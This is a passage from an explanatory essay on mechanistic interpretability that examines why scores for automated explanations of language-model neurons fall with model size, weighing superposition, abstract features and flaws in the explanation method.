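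Some shared neurons had near duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these duplicates may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. If so, a neuron could match across models because of its main feature and still be polysemantic.

Gurnee and colleagues found a less consistent relationship with size than Dravid and colleagues did. The share of shared neurons was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and less than a third of that in GPT-2 Medium. Size alone probably doesn't explain this drop, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but a share of only 1.26%. GPT-2 Small also had more shared neurons in total than GPT-2 Medium, about 1,530, whereas Dravid and colleagues found that the number grows with size. Gurnee and colleagues considered GPT-2 Small an outlier. They noted that a falling share would fit OpenAI's explanation scores, but left the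 question open.

The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on five GPT-2 Small models three quarters of the way through training. About 11% of neurons were shared at a threshold of 0.4, 6% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6. Percentages from studies with different matching rules are therefore not comparable, although a trend within one study can still be informative.

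Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all shared neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This would mean that a small minority of neurons accounts for most of the MLP layers' effect on predictions. The result is surprising because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it needs confirmation in larger models. If it holds, a low average explanation score would mostly reflect neurons that have little effect on predictions.

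### The effect on average explanation scores

A shrinking share of clean neurons would lower the average explanation score, but probably not by much. For example, if 5% of a small model's neurons are shared and their explanations average 0.60, while those of the other neurons average 0.15, the overall average is about 0.173. If the model grows fiftyfold and the share falls to about 1%, the overall average drops to 0.155, a decline of about a tenth. If the shared neurons also become cleaner and their average rises to 0.80, the overall average is 0.157.

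A steep decline would therefore have to come mainly from lower scores among the other neurons. GPT-5.4's judgements suggest that these neurons become more mixed in vision models. Their kurtosis was already near zero in small language models and had little room to fall, so it is weak evidence about whether their inputs became more mixed in language models.

Dravid and colleagues had a language model describe some shared neurons in fewer than ten words, but did not score the descriptions on how well they predicted the neurons' activity. Scoring explanations separately for shared and unshared neurons in small and large Pythia models would show whether the unshared ones cause the decline.

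## Whether larger models put more features into each neuron

If scores fall steeply with size, most of the fall has to come from neurons that do not recur across models, since these are the large majority. The usual explanation is superposition, which depends on three claims: neurons are polysemantic because models represent more features than they have neurons, larger models have more features per neuron, and neurons with more features get lower explanation scores. The second claim is the weakest, because larger models also have more neurons.

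### Why features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The simplest one compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. If m is smaller than n, these directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the network must either drop some features or let their directions overlap. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

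Suppose a network has two dimensions to represent three equally important features, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. If the network gives two features a dimension each and drops the third, its best output for the dropped feature is that feature's average, p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p).

The network could instead keep all three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −½. When only the first feature is present, WᵀWx is (1, −½, −½). The two halves are interference caused by the overlap, but ReLU turns them into zeros, so the reconstruction is perfect. When the first two features are present, the result is (½, ½, −1). ReLU turns this into (½, ½, 0), which has a squared error of ½. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the network outputs zeros, for an error of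 3. With b set to zero, the expected error is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + p^3\cdot 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

The network could also give one feature its own dimension and point the other two in opposite directions along the second dimension. The loss is then 2p².

| Chance that each feature is present | Error if the network drops one feature | Error if two features share one dimension | Error if three features share two dimensions |
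|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00020 | 0.00015 |

The three errors are equal when p is 1/3. For rarer features, keeping all three gives the smallest error. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, so the error is proportional to p. Sharing causes an error only when two features appear together, which happens with a probability of about p² for each pair.

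Without ReLU, the halves would stay in the output, so every feature would cause an error even when it appeared alone. For rare features, the total error would be about 1.5p, which is worse than dropping one feature.

Networks trained to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

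*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* measures this sharing by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the example with three directions, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of available dimensions.

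No nonlinearity acts on the numbers in h and their axes are arbitrary, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When each feature was present 30% of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. The network had fewer neurons than features in every case, so a shortage of neurons alone does not make them polysemantic. The features also have to be rare enough that sharing neurons adds less error than ignoring some features.

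Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people whom the training text probably mentions less than once in a million tokens. The theory of superposition also fits their experience that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, since that layer might have to distinguish rare cases like "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The performance loss in SoLU models without the extra LayerNorm is further indirect support. But Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

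### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even when a network has plenty of neurons. A network starts with random weights, so each feature is slightly correlated with some neurons before training. If training favors sparse activity, the neuron initially most correlated with a feature tends to become the only one that represents it. Two unrelated features may both start out most correlated with the same neuron, which then comes to represent both.

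With m neurons, the chance of this for any two features is 1/m, and n features form about n²/2 pairs. In the toy network, a shared neuron survives training only if its weights for the two features have opposite signs, which happens half the time. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m. For 256 features, the formula gives these values:

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
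|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

Networks trained with 256 to 4,096 neurons followed this trend closely. However, each of their inputs contained only one feature, so features that shared a neuron never interfered with each other. If two features often appeared together, training would probably put them in different neurons, though most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together in real text. The toy neurons can also take negative values, so one neuron can represent two features with opposite signs, which a ReLU neuron in a transformer cannot do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues observed the mechanism both in simplified settings and in trained models.

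Feature directions can also be rotated relative to the neurons. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Chance and superposition could both contribute to polysemanticity in the same model. In the formula, the share of polysemantic neurons is n²/4m divided by m, which depends only on the ratio of features (n) to neurons (m). The share therefore stays the same if both double, and falls if features increase more slowly than neurons. On either account, neurons in larger models become more mixed only if features increase faster than neurons or something else about the representation changes.

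### How fast the number of features would have to grow

Suppose a model has F features and N neurons, and each feature activates s neurons on average. Then the average number of features per neuron is

$$k = \frac{F \times s}{N}$$

If a layer has 10,000 neurons and 40,000 features, and each feature uses two neurons, then each neuron takes part in 8 features on average. The average is the same in a layer with a hundred times as many neurons and features, as long as each feature still uses two neurons. If each feature in the larger layer uses four neurons instead, the average rises to 16. Polysemanticity can therefore increase while superposition, in the sense of the ratio of features to dimensions, stays constant.

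If the explanation score falls as 1/√k, where k is the number of features per neuron, then k must quadruple for the score to halve. The largest of Dravid and colleagues' language models has fifty times as many neurons as the smallest, so for the score to halve across that range, the total number of features would have to grow 200-fold, unless each feature were also spread over more neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with 400 equally important features and far fewer dimensions. The number of features per dimension depended on how rare the features were, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features that the network learned. They left open whether superposition in real models would disappear with enough scale, remain constant or increase.

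*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy network with equally important features and distinguishes networks that represent some of the features from those that represent all of them. Once a network represents every feature, it has no more to add, so making it wider can only lower the number of features per dimension.

Features in language are not equally important, so the result depends on how quickly their importance declines. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* solves for the best allocation in a toy network that computes a weighted sum of squares. Write v for a feature's importance and K for its kurtosis, which is roughly 1/p for a feature present with probability p. The best capacity is

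$$C = \frac{(K-1)\,v/\lambda - 2}{K-3}$$

for K above 3, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Here λ is the importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension, and it falls as the network grows. If features are present 1% of the time, K is about 100. A feature then gets some capacity as long as its importance is at least a fiftieth of λ.

To see what happens as the network grows, we can apply this formula to two invented patterns of importance. In one, the rth feature has importance proportional to 1/r², so there is a long tail of less important features. In the other, each feature is 1% less important than the one before, so importance eventually drops much faster. The number of features represented per dimension is then approximately:

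| Dimensions | Importance falls as 1/r² | Importance falls by 1% per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

With the long tail, a larger network always has more features worth storing in shared dimensions, so the amount of superposition stays constant. Superposition nearly disappears with the shorter tail, because the features worth storing this way soon become a small minority. Neither tail alone makes the number of features per dimension rise. It could rise if less important features are also rarer, because rare features interfere less when they share dimensions, and a larger network could then pack the additional ones more tightly.

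Language plausibly has a long tail of rare features. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models learn rarer features, and the passages that activate shared neurons in the Pythia models shift towards code and mathematics as model size increases. This makes it reasonable to expect superposition to persist in larger models. It is weaker evidence that superposition increases, because larger models also have more neurons.

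### Wider toy networks have cleaner neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons while keeping the task the same. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover the features. Each feature was present about once in 64 inputs. To measure monosemanticity, they presented the features one at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all of them. They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

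Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another 5 had two. The share of monosemantic neurons peaked when the layer had one neuron per feature, though the researchers suspected it would have kept rising in the widest layers with longer training.

The experiment could not have supported the idea that larger models have more polysemantic neurons, although its result seems to contradict that idea. It fixed the number of features at 512, so going from 256 neurons to 1,024 cut the number of features per neuron from 2 to 0.5. A larger language model may use its additional neurons partly for features that a smaller model ignores.

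The experiment also shows that the numbers of features and neurons do not determine how polysemantic the neurons are. Networks of the same size reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, and higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. Giving the neurons negative initial offsets, so that they started inactive, also made most networks highly monosemantic. These networks performed better than the more polysemantic ones above 512 neurons, but slightly worse at 256, 384 and 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons.

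These effects of training could confound comparisons between language models. Developers usually train larger models with lower learning rates, which might make the models' neurons more polysemantic for a reason unrelated to the number of features. Training length could matter too. In the toy networks, monosemantic neurons kept appearing after the loss had almost stopped improving, probably because the networks were still learning the rarest features. All the Pythia models saw the same number of tokens, so the larger ones may have been further from finishing this process. Nobody has tested either possibility in a family of language models, and the toy results may not apply to them.

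### Overlap in real language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps between directions in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They took the directions from the language model head, the matrix that turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one vector for each token, and they treated the tokens as the features.

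All the token vectors had lengths clearly above zero, although the vocabulary contains more than 50,000 tokens and the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions. The models therefore represent every token, and the token directions have to overlap. For v vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{v-m}{m(v-1)}}$$

For three vectors in two dimensions, this is ½, the overlap in the earlier example. It approaches 1/√m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap in the real models roughly followed 1/m, so it is about half as large in a model twice as wide.

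This suggests that the directions for a fixed set of features interfere less in larger models. The number of tokens per dimension also falls as a model gets wider. With about 50,000 tokens, it drops from 65 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 residual dimensions, to 31 in the largest, which has 1,600. But these counts include only tokens, not the more abstract features that larger models may add. The 1/m trend is also weak evidence about how a model arranges its features, because directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m.

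The study's measurements concern the residual stream, not neurons. We cannot tell from a token's vector in the language model head which neurons respond to that token or how many other features those neurons respond to. The study supports the claim that language models pack many directions into few dimensions, but it does not show that larger models have more features per neuron.

One result from the same study suggests how the number of features could grow faster than the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks with a modified rule that kept every feature's vector close to length 1. If the data contained enough features, around m²/2 of them had vectors longer than 1, with small overlaps between them, where m is the number of dimensions. A GPT-2 layer has 4m neurons, so there would be room for about 96 such features per neuron in the smallest GPT-2 and 200 in the largest.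 But this estimate counts the features that could fit into the residual stream. When Elhage and colleagues used ordinary training, the number of features the network kept only doubled when the number of dimensions did.

In the study's data, token frequencies in four text collections followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the thousandth most common token appears about a tenth as often as the hundredth. If other features have a similarly long tail, larger models are unlikely to run out of new ones to represent soon. However, a feature's importance also depends on how much it helps to predict the next token, and a common feature may help very little.

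### When extra features lower the score

Having more features per neuron would lower a larger model's explanation scores only if those features affected the neuron's strong activations. In the absolute-value networks, Elhage and colleagues saw many neurons with one heavily weighted main feature and several secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the main feature, while its weaker activations are much more mixed.

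In one arrangement, a neuron's input weights for two features had sizes of about 2 and ½. If the features are equally common and equally strong, an explanation that names only the first can still score about 0.97, so leaving out the second barely lowers the score. But the second feature can matter just as much to the network's output, because the output weights are reversed, with ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second.

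A larger model could therefore add many weak features to its neurons without changing the neurons' scores much. The additional features could explain a steep fall in scores only if they activated the neuron about as strongly as the existing ones, or appeared much more often.

Estimating the number of features in a neuron from its score is also risky. Under the 1/√k rule, the average score of 0.16 in Chen's GPT-2 XL sample would mean about 39 equally strong features per neuron. That is probably too many, because mistakes by the explainer and the simulator also lower the score.

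### Telling rising superposition from constant superposition

Features per dimension are easy to count in a toy network. The direction of a stored feature has a length of about 1 and that of an ignored feature a length near 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives 1.5 for the three features in two dimensions. Researchers have no list of features to start from in a language model, so *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition and compares the results with the simple count in toy networks.

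*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that neuron labels establish neither how many features there are nor how their directions are arranged. Separately recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions would be stronger evidence of superposition. Sparse autoencoders can help find candidate features, but Barez and colleagues caution that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Researchers also choose how many latents an autoencoder has, so using a larger autoencoder for a larger model could make the number of features appear to grow.

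A better test would measure every model in one family the same way, for example by counting the features needed to reconstruct a fixed share of the MLP activity. If superposition is constant, Pythia-6.9B should need about 43 times as many features as Pythia-70M, because it has about 43 times as many neurons. If it needs 172 times as many, the number of features per neuron has quadrupled, provided that each feature still uses the same number of neurons.

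Researchers would also need to check individual neurons. They could pick neurons at random from matching depths, sample inputs from the whole range of each neuron's activity, and count how many features account for most of its squared activity. If that number rose with model size and the scores fell by about as much as the increase would predict, superposition would be a good explanation for the decline. If the number stayed the same while the scores fell, something else would have to explain the decline. Judging by eye whether the inputs are related would not be enough for this count, since one abstract feature can look like several.

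## Whether larger models represent more abstract features

The passages that activate a neuron can look unrelated but still have something in common. If larger models have more neurons like this, their explanation scores could fall even though each of these neurons has only one meaning. That meaning may be hard to put into a short phrase because it is abstract or because no human word for it exists. A meaning can be narrow without being abstract or lacking a word.

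### Abstract, specialised and unfamiliar features

A feature is more abstract the less it depends on the identity of the current token. The feature "the word 'school'" is not abstract, because the token alone determines whether it is present. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "any clause that describes music", which is abstract because almost any token can occur in such a clause.

A per-token lookup table, which OpenAI used as a baseline, gives a way to measure this. The table stores a neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average wherever the token appears. No other prediction based on the token alone correlates better with the neuron's activity. If a is the activation and t the token, the correlation is

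$$r_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t])}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}}$$

A neuron that fires equally strongly on every "school" and on nothing else gets a table score of 1. A neuron that always fires on "school", "copper" and "Tuesday" also gets a 1, although it is polysemantic. Responding to unrelated words therefore does not lower the table score by itself, and a low score means that the neuron depends on context.

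A specialised feature is narrow, like one for the word "die" in Afrikaans, and may be easy to describe. An unfamiliar feature is one that people have no word for. OpenAI allowed for single concepts of this kind, and Elhage and colleagues call them "alien". They add that some features make no sense until someone proposes the right hypothesis and then become obvious, so a feature may not stay unfamiliar for long.

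Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the middle layers of their models that fires on numbers only when they count people. Suppose that 2% of tokens are numbers and that a fifth of these count people. The table would then predict 0.2 for every number and score about 0.44. The explanation "numbers that count people" could score close to 1, so an abstract feature can be easy to state. The neuron's activity may still be hard to predict, because in English the number usually comes before the noun. The neuron has to fire on "three" before the model has processed "nurses", so its activity reflects a guess about the noun. An explanation based on the later text will be wrong wherever that guess was wrong.

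In larger models, the hexadecimal neuron splits into neurons for single characters, which are more specialised but no more abstract. The original neuron depends on whether the text is hexadecimal, and the neuron for "3" depends on both that and the token.

The late neuron that fires on "st" when the next token should be "rag" does not fire on most occurrences of "st", so its table score would be low and it counts as abstract under the definition. It is still familiar, since "about to write 'stragglers'" describes it well, though that description refers to the output rather than the input.

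### Splitting and falling scores

Splitting should make neurons easier to explain. Elhage and colleagues found that one neuron, which responded to tokens that are German in context but also occur in English, split into neurons for particular words, such as "die" in German. These neurons take fewer words to describe than the original.

Scores could fall anyway if most of a larger model's neurons do not come from splitting. Suppose a small model's neurons score 0.20 on average. If a quarter of the larger model's neurons come from splitting and average 0.30, and the rest average 0.10, the overall average drops to 0.15. Elhage and colleagues observed only "several cases" of splitting, so there is no reason to think it affects most neurons.

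Splitting could also lower scores directly if explanations do not narrow along with the neurons. If the 16 hexadecimal characters are equally common and each is a token, the explanation "hexadecimal text" has perfect recall for the "3" neuron but a precision of only 1/16. Its score is about √(1/16), or 0.25, although the same phrase would fit the original neuron perfectly. An explainer given every token's activation should be able to identify "3" as the only character that matters. But Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's project, noticed that GPT-4's explanations were overly broad, so they may fail to reflect subtler splits.

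### Abstraction by depth

There is better evidence that features differ by depth than by model size. In Elhage and colleagues' models, some early neurons assemble words, including one for "Trend" followed by "ing". Others distinguish between uses of the same token, such as "<" in Python, chat logs and web pages. The neuron for counting people is in the middle layers, and the one for "st" and "rag" is in the last layers.

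Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, found a similar pattern by comparing languages. They gave 100 Bible verses in several translations to BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, and averaged each neuron's activation over each verse. They then measured how similar the activations were for pairs of verses. For example, if two unrelated verses had a similarity of 0.60 in the same language and 0.45 in different languages, the effect of language would be 0.15. If the same verse in two languages had a similarity of 0.55, the effect of meaning would be 0.10. In the version with 7.1 billion parameters, language mattered most in the first and last layers, and meaning mattered most in the middle.

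Two studies that used other methods agree. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found that models build higher-order linguistic features in their middle layers, where a measure of the representation's complexity peaks. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found features shared across many languages and language-specific processing that emerges in later layers. All three studies describe whole layers or features spread over many neurons, so they don't show that a typical neuron in the middle layers has one abstract meaning.

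Abstract features with ordinary names can also occur in the first layer of a small model. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson analysed its input at the word "the", which is the same in both, and found that earlier words such as "favour" and "London" shift that input in one direction, while "color" and "Texas" shift it in the other.

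Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's scores fell with depth in a comparison of three methods: the usual explanations, the lookup table, and explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top tokens. The fall in the table's score is the clearest evidence that deeper neurons represent more abstract features, because responding to more unrelated words would not lower that score. It does not rule out polysemanticity, because a neuron could mix several features that each depend on context.

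Singh and colleagues also found that explanation scores got worse in later layers of BERT, an older language model from Google. The units they explained came from a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. Such methods aim to separate the features that neurons mix, so mixing is a less likely cause of this decline. However, Singh and colleagues based their explanations on short phrases, which would miss anything that depends on a longer passage.

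If larger models add mostly middle layers, their average neuron could become more abstract without any change in what a given layer does. But abstraction alone does not easily explain the low scores in the last layers. If features are most abstract in the middle, scores should recover after that, but Atkinson and Feucht report only a decline. Neurons like the one for "st" and "rag" may partly explain the low scores in the last layers.

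### Neurons defined by their effect on the output

An explainer that sees only activating passages can describe such a neuron only if its effect on the output leaves a visible pattern in the input. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mostly on sentences about business and competition. When it fires, it makes words about war more likely. Both facts are needed to infer that the unit probably helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

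A neuron can even make the model less likely to predict the token it detects. Voita and colleagues found that more than 80% of the token detectors in OPT do this. The "school" detector promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" but suppresses "school", which makes sense because the model has just read that word and needs a different one next.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual descriptions, based on top-activating examples, with two kinds based on outputs. One uses the unit's output weights to list the 50 tokens it promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The other sets the unit to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turned each list into a description.

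They then tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced higher activation on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the subject model wrote text. A judge saw this text and two others written with different units amplified, and had to pick the one that fitted the description, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

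| Description based on | Output test, autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 | Input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 49% | 86% |
| Output weights | 56% | 71% |
| Effect of amplifying the unit | 55% | 74% |

The latents in the first column come from the residual stream. Input-based and output-based descriptions each did better on the matching test, and combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests. This is fairly good evidence that input-based explanations leave out part of what a unit does. Since May 2025, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a modified version of OpenAI's explainer prompt, has also listed the tokens that a unit promotes most.

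It is much weaker evidence about explanation scores, which depend only on predicting when a neuron fires. Adding output information to the top-activating examples raised the pass rate for Llama neurons on the input test from 86% to only about 87%, which is within the margin of error. But this test is easy to pass. The description "fires on the token 'st'" would pass for the "rag" neuron if only some of the five sentences activated the neuron, even though the description predicts far too much activity. Such mistakes lower explanation scores, so output information could improve the scores more than this test suggests.

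Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of descriptions for 100 latents in Gemma 2, choosing cases where both descriptions had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered complementary aspects, as in the war example. For another 23%, the output tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating passages did, and for 13% there was no clear relation. So even a description that passes may be narrower than the concept the unit represents. These percentages do not apply to ordinary neurons, because the sample included only latents with successful descriptions.

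Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent when the text collection contains none. The team built prompts for 1,850 latents that had never fired on a reference collection, using the latents' output tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the activated latents responded to a prompt with a single ordinary token, which shows that the collection had missed inputs but is little evidence that the descriptions were right.

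Output-based methods describe units through tokens, so they may fail for features that words do not express, such as a position in the text, and would probably also fail for unfamiliar concepts.

### The evidence on size

The main objection to this explanation is that the evidence on model size is largely anecdotal. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that their 64-layer model represented more sophisticated concepts, but they did not measure this. Dravid and colleagues found a shift towards code and mathematics in larger models' shared neurons, but this is evidence of specialisation rather than abstraction. A neuron for JavaScript, for example, is specialised but easy to describe.

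The most systematic evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who compared five BLOOM models, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and found that neuron activity depended less on language and more on meaning as the models grew. This is a trend towards abstraction as defined here, since translations of a verse share few tokens. But the measure averages activity over a whole verse and combines all the layers, so it can't show how many neurons changed. A neuron that responds to rain in every language might also be no harder to describe than one that responds to the English word "rain".

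*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar contrast for groups of features that work together. The groups that do not depend on a particular language were more prominent in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. With only two models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences in training.

Training can greatly affect how abstract a model's features are. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched 20 open models for neurons that matter in all six of the languages they tested. The ratio of these to neurons that matter in only one language rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and again to Qwen2.5-7B, which are all about the same size. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, so their results may not apply to MLP neurons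 alone. If newer models become more abstract at a fixed size, comparing an old small model with a new large one would exaggerate the effect of size.

Larger models also gain concrete features. In the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000 because each layer detects mostly different tokens. These detectors are rare, but their number grows with model size, so not all of the extra neurons represent abstract features.

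### A test for one shared meaning

To find out whether abstraction lowers the scores, researchers would have to separate neurons with one abstract meaning from neurons with several simple ones. They could sample neurons and passages from several Pythia models, as in the superposition test. A program would group the passages by similarity, perhaps using one of the recent tools that split a neuron's activity into separate meanings. One person would describe each group, and another would look for a single description that covers them all.

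Suppose a neuron fires in lists of citations, tables of star positions and company accounts. In every passage, the model might be adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so that the next number ends in 5. The neuron could then represent one feature, even though the passages seem to show three. A reader who knows this rule, rather than only the three topics, could predict where the neuron fires in a new kind of text, such as a sports table.

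A third person should therefore apply the shared description to new passages without seeing the activations. Some passages should be near misses, such as sums with other final digits, because otherwise a vague description like "text with numbers" would pass the test. The researchers should also mix groups from different neurons and ask people to find a shared description for the mixture. If people often find one, agreement on the real neurons is only weak evidence of a shared feature.

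If the shared description predicts activity as well as the separate ones do, the neuron probably has one abstract meaning. If only the separate descriptions work, it is probably polysemantic, but it could also have a single meaning that nobody recognised. To check, researchers could train a classifier on all the groups but one, using another model's representation of the text, and test it on the group left out. If the classifier predicts the neuron's activity there, the groups have something in common that no reader could name. Abstraction could explain the falling scores only if neurons with one abstract or unfamiliar meaning became more common as the models grew and scored worse than neurons with one simple meaning.

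## Whether the explanations and scores are at fault

OpenAI's method has well-documented faults, and newer methods get much higher scores. However, a fault that is equally bad at every model size would lower all the scores, so only a fault that gets worse as the subject model grows can explain the decline.

Suppose the best possible phrase for a neuron, applied without mistakes, would predict activity that has a correlation of d with the neuron's real activity. The phrase that the explainer actually writes, and the simulator's attempt to apply it, give a prediction that has a correlation of e with this ideal one. If the mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the neuron's activity, the explanation score is

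$$r = d \times e$$

The neuron determines d, and the method largely determines e. If d is 0.6 and e is 0.5 in a small model, the score is 0.30. A score of 0.15 in a larger model could mean that d has fallen to 0.3 or that e has fallen to 0.25. Running a better method on both models would help separate the two cases. With an e of 0.9 for both models, the better method would give scores of 0.54 and 0.27 if d had fallen, but 0.54 for both if only the old method's e had fallen. None of the teams below that tried to improve neuron explanations compared several sizes of one model family, so for each fault we have to ask whether there is a reason for it to grow with model size.

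### Wrong explanations that score well

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL explanations that scored at least 0.8. They used two tests, which they illustrate with the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003".

The first test treats the explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every mention of these years and on nothing else. The test strings could include "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and unrelated ones such as "pizza" and "$5.75". If the neuron does not fire on "2001", the explanation is too broad and its precision falls. Its recall falls if the neuron fires on "pizza", which the explanation leaves out. For each real explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large text collection for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them.

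The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the team paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contain information about their neurons. But many were obviously wrong. According to its explanation, one neuron fires on the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, but it fired on "Einstein" and not on "Stephen Hawking". Within this group, explanation scores barely correlated with F1 (−0.1), although the narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation.

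The recall of 0.50 may slightly understate the quality of the explanations. The test counts weak and strong activations equally, since anything above zero counts as firing, whereas the explanation score depends mostly on strong activations. The precision of 0.64 is harder to explain this way, because over a third of the strings predicted to activate the neuron did not activate it at all.

The second test checks whether the neuron plays a causal role. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run this prompt but replace the neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the model isn't relying on this neuron for the year.

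Huang and colleagues replaced the activations of many neurons at once. They chose groups of explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which together cover 27% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capital cities. Replacing neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as replacing randomly chosen ones, except for numbers. Replacing neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had much more effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked those words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The team found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer.

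The two tests give good reasons not to use OpenAI's explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but they do not explain why most scores are low. The second test concerns a neuron's effect on the output, while the explanation describes only its inputs, and one neuron among 307,200 may have little effect even if its explanation is correct. Scoring missed the errors found in the first test, which made the scores too high. These errors could contribute to the decline in scores only if small models had more of these inflated scores, and Huang and colleagues audited only GPT-2 XL.

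Vague wording is more likely to lower scores. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues note that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza, so the simulator has to guess. A broad phrase is less precise once neurons split into more specific ones, as the hexadecimal example showed, so this fault could grow with model size. But nobody has measured whether explanations are too broad more often in larger models.

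### Top-activating examples

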